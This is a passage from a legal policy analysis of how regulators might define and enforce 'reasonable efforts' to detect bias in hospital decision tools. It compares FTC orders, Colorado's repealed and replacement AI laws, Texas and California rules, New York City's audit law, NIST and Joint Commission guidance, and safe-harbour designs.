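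In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. It assumed that LabMD's carelessness could count as an unfair practice, but objected that the order demanded a complete overhaul of the company's security without explaining how to do it. A court can punish someone for contempt only if they disobeyed a clear command. The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of leaving out some security measure. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme included the measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would settle the matter.

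A duty of reasonable care can still be enforceable after this ruling. Courts in negligence cases regularly decide what was reasonable, but they do so after the event and do not punish anyone for disobeying an order. OCR could therefore find that a hospital had breached 92.210. But if a court then ordered the hospital only to make reasonable efforts in future, that order would have the same fault as the one in LabMD. To avoid that fault, the order would need to name the tools, the comparisons and the deadlines.

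The FTC's later orders were more specific, and its December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes close to specifying an audit. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, was more likely to produce them in mainly Black and Asian areas, and led staff to search an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, even though the vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for it.

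The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. If it used any similar system, it had to test the system beforehand and at least once a year, in conditions close to real use. It had to check whether errors varied with characteristics such as race, sex and age, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

Other companies can read the order to learn what the FTC considered careful, but the order bound only Rite Aid and came years after the searches. Nobody will learn whether the tests would have reduced the errors, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025.

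### Credit for recognised practice

OCR already rewards good practice when it enforces the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" protection for electronic patient records. In January 2021 Congress amended a related law, the HITECH Act, to make HHS consider whether an organisation has had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and practices that HHS developed with the health care industry.

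An organisation that can prove this may get a smaller fine, a shorter audit or a lighter settlement, but not immunity. HHS cannot increase an organisation's fine for lacking the practices. OCR has explained that the practices must be in use throughout the organisation, so written policies alone are not enough.

The main weakness is that OCR does not normally publish how much the credit was worth, so a hospital cannot compare the benefit with the cost of the work. Another problem with copying the scheme for decision tools is that Section 1557 has no scale of fines to reduce, so the credit would have to be a quicker investigation or fewer conditions in a settlement. OCR could offer that without new legislation, since it already considers whether an organisation had a process for evaluating its tools.

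### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the most ambitious attempt to define reasonable care for AI. It would have required developers of high-risk AI and the organisations using it to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact. It covered decisions about health care, jobs, housing, loans and several other services.

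Unlike 92.210, the Act also listed what an organisation using AI had to do. It needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a major change, and a yearly check that the system was not discriminating. It also had to tell people about the AI and let them appeal. If the state's attorney general sued an organisation that had met these requirements, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

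The drafting was slightly circular, because an organisation was presumed to have taken reasonable care if it had "complied with this section", and the section included the duty of reasonable care itself. Lawmakers presumably meant compliance with the section's specific requirements.

A separate defence protected an organisation that found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. To qualify, the organisation also had to follow both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or an equivalent framework. This was a good answer to the objection that audit duties reward ignorance, because an organisation that discovered its own violation would have been better off than one that waited for the attorney general to find it.

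Organisations with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the programme and the assessments if they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the developer's impact assessment. They still owed reasonable care. A rural clinic that qualified would have had a cheap, clear way to comply, but its patients would have depended heavily on the developer's honesty.

### Why Colorado repealed it

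Nobody used the presumption, because the Act never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes two failed attempts to amend it, the second ending in a last-minute delay to 30 June. CFO Dive reports that Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

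On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement for the Act, based closely on a working group's proposal. The new law removed the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the yearly assessments. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal in July still singled out the repealed Act.

The Act's history shows how hard it is to enact a presumption, but not whether one improves audits. Adding detail did not satisfy the critics, because some objected to the vague duty and others to the work that the specific requirements involved.

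The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly regulates what organisations tell people. From 1 January 2027, an organisation must give notice when a tool will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can ask the organisation to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must look at the main evidence and must "not default to the system output". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's start.

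These requirements hardly apply to hospitals and insurers bound by HIPAA, except when they make decisions about jobs. Otherwise, they only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus an explanation if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. But the law's rules on liability do apply to them. In a claim under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between a tool's developer and its user, such as a hospital, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

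Compliance with the new law is explicitly not a defence under any other law. This differs greatly from the presumption in the 2024 Act, although that presumption would have applied only to suits by the attorney general.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a survey of 75 state and federal bills, identifies the main problem with laws of this kind: notices and appeals can help individuals but are ill-suited to correcting bias in a whole system. A patient who learns why a score ranked her low will not learn that it also ranked most other disabled patients low.

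The new law has not ended the argument about vagueness. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them, and points out that the promise does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, or a formal opportunity to fix violations first. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

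### Testing as a defence or as evidence

Texas kept a defence similar to Colorado's but attached it to a much narrower ban. Its AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. An organisation can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback or testing, or, if it substantially follows a NIST framework or an equivalent, through an internal review.

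This protection is less useful than it looks. A test can show that a score ranks Black patients too low, but it can hardly show that the hospital intended this. A hospital that designed its score without that intent would not need the defence, because it would not have broken the act. The defence might help a large organisation that discovers an employee has deliberately set a tool to exclude people.

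The employment rules that California brought into force on 1 October 2025 are more flexible. If someone claims that an automated system discriminated against them, evidence of bias testing is relevant, and so is the lack of it. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the tests, their results, and the employer's response to them. The rules apply to a hospital when it screens job applicants but not when it ranks patients.

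Under these rules, a vendor's one-page certificate would probably count for little, and a careful test followed by a sensible repair would probably count for quite a lot. An employer that found a bias and ignored it would have created evidence against itself. This approach is closer than a fixed checklist to how a good investigator would judge reasonable efforts. But an employer can't be certain in advance that its efforts will be enough, and it is too early to tell how much weight courts will give to a test.

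### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest example of a fixed rule. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tools.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, although they may leave out very small groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The employer might still face a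 claim under other discrimination laws.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider usually cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law. The employer may not use an AI decision tool, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement.

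The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Even exact rules need someone to check compliance, because candidates seldom know enough to complain.

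The impact ratio would also be a poor measure for a hospital. The table shows two invented groups of patients and a score that selects some of them for extra help. Everyone it selects needs the help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who need extra help | 100 | 200 |
| Patients selected | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
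| Patients in need whom the score misses | 0 | 100 |

The ratio is perfect, but the score misses half the group B patients who need help. A better score would select all 200 of them, but group A's ratio would fall to 0.5, which would look like serious bias against group A. A hospital judged on this ratio would have a reason to keep the worse score.

A required ratio could also create legal trouble. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for a group of mostly white firefighters who sued after their city discarded the results of a promotion exam because of racial differences in who passed. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* found that testing or adjusting a system's results was the most common method in the bills it surveyed, and warned that *Ricci* and later rulings cast some doubt on this method. Measuring a gap is much safer than adjusting individual results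 by race to close it.

### Voluntary standards

Hospitals can also follow voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. It groups the work into governing (deciding who is responsible), mapping (working out how an organisation uses a system and whom it affects), measuring the risks and managing them. It does not set a pass mark, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A hospital could therefore say it follows NIST whether it compares miss rates every year or only holds a quarterly meeting.

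Even so, the framework may gain legal weight. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using such frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, even though Colorado no longer requires them. If enough businesses do, a court could hear evidence that following one is customary.

Guidance written for hospitals is more likely to become custom there. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven areas are governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It encourages hospitals to find out whether a vendor tested a tool for bias and whether the test suits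 the patients they treat.

The guidance is voluntary, but a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission has good reason to read it. Courts have accepted accreditation standards as evidence of reasonable care since *Darling* in 1965. If the guidance became a condition of accreditation, a hospital that had never asked its vendor about bias would find it much harder to argue that not asking was normal practice.

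Like the NIST framework, the guidance mostly describes a process. A hospital could follow it in all seven areas and still measure the wrong kind of error or test the tool on too few patients.

### What exact rules gain and lose

With an exact rule, a small organisation does not have to guess what a standard like "reasonable efforts" requires, a question a large hospital can pay lawyers to answer. But an organisation can obey an exact rule without reducing any harm, as the impact ratio shows, and the rule does not adapt to new tools or evidence.

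Exact rules work best against a fault that experts already understand. The transplant network's ban on race-adjusted kidney scores succeeded because it prohibited one calculation, a tested replacement existed, and the network controlled the waiting list. New York City tried to write one rule for every hiring tool without knowing what faults any of them had. HHS faces the same difficulty with commercial risk scores, whose faults may differ from product to product. It could more safely prescribe steps for finding faults, such as keeping a list of tools and questioning vendors, than a single measure of fairness.

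### A guide with legal protection

La Cava and colleagues propose an implementation guide, which would fall between a rule and a standard and be less demanding for small organisations. They want the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, or a similar body to convene experts to write it. Organisations that followed the guide would get some legal protection. The guide could build on testing methods that industry and academic groups are already developing.

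They leave open how the protection would work, which is the hardest part. They suggest that OCR could announce a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects whoever takes them, but question how much courts would defer to it after recent changes in administrative law. OCR could keep its own promise not to pursue hospitals that followed the guide, but the promise would not bind a patient who sued, and a later administration could withdraw it, as Crenshaw's complaint about Colorado illustrates.

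HHS could give hospitals firmer protection by amending 92.210 itself. That would be slow, because the original rule took nearly two years from draft to final version. Even then, HHS could not excuse discrimination that Section 1557 prohibits, and a patient could still sue for negligence under state law. Congress could go further, but the HITECH amendment suggests that it might prefer to give credit rather than immunity.

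### How strong a safe harbour should be

A safe harbour would help small organisations most, because they could follow a short list without paying for legal advice. It could also make organisations less tempted to avoid looking for faults, and give hospitals the shared tests they need to pool results.

The main objection is that organisations will soon do no more than the minimum. Suppose a hospital has done everything in the guide, and another check costing $10,000 would prevent an expected $30,000 of harm (invented figures). Reasonable efforts would normally require the check, but a complete safe harbour would remove the legal reason to pay for it. Patients would bear the $30,000 of harm, and those the tool injured might get no compensation.

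How serious this is depends on the strength of the protection, which varies a good deal between existing laws.

| Law | What the organisation does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| HITECH amendment | Keeps recognised security practices in use for 12 months | Possible lighter treatment by OCR |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never in force) | Meets the specific requirements | A presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general can rebut |
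| Texas's AI act | Finds its own violation by an approved method | A defence against the attorney general |
| California's employment rules | Tests for bias and responds | Evidence that a court can weigh |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Gets and publishes a yearly audit | Permission to use the tool, but no protection from discrimination claims |

A rebuttable presumption is the best compromise for 92.210. The clinic would know that it had probably done enough, and OCR could still point to the $10,000 check if the hospital had an obvious reason to run it. The presumption should not cover a risk the organisation already knew about and ignored. Otherwise, a hospital could complete the guide's checklist, receive a vendor's warning about disabled patients the next day, and leave it unread without losing the presumption.

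### Who writes the guide and keeps it current

A guide written mainly by vendors would deserve the same suspicion as a professional guideline, and large health systems may favour steps that only they can afford. The Coalition for Health AI includes both vendors and large health systems. Small clinics and patients should therefore help to write any guide that carries legal protection, and its authors should publish their financial interests and the evidence for each step.

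Standards written by government agencies have different weaknesses. Colorado's 2024 Act tied its defence to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, which would have kept the law up to date without new legislation. It would also have let a federal agency change the state's protection against discrimination. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If lawmakers base a safe harbour on someone else's document, they should name a particular version and review each new one before accepting it.

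Someone also has to decide who is qualified to check compliance. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two California laws signed in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register is due by 1 January 2029, and that only registered auditors may then carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group warned that separate state standards would add to fragmentation. The laws cover audits of compliance with state law, so a hospital's check under 92.210 alone may fall outside them.

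The kidney equation shows why a guide also needs an expiry date. If HHS had written a safe harbour in 2019 for hospitals using widely accepted equations, it would have covered the race adjustment. Hospitals could then have kept using the old equation after September 2021 without legal risk until HHS revised the guide. Protection for each tool should lapse after a fixed period, say two years, unless someone reviews the evidence again. It should end sooner if a recognised professional body finds the tool harmful, with enough notice for hospitals to change their software.
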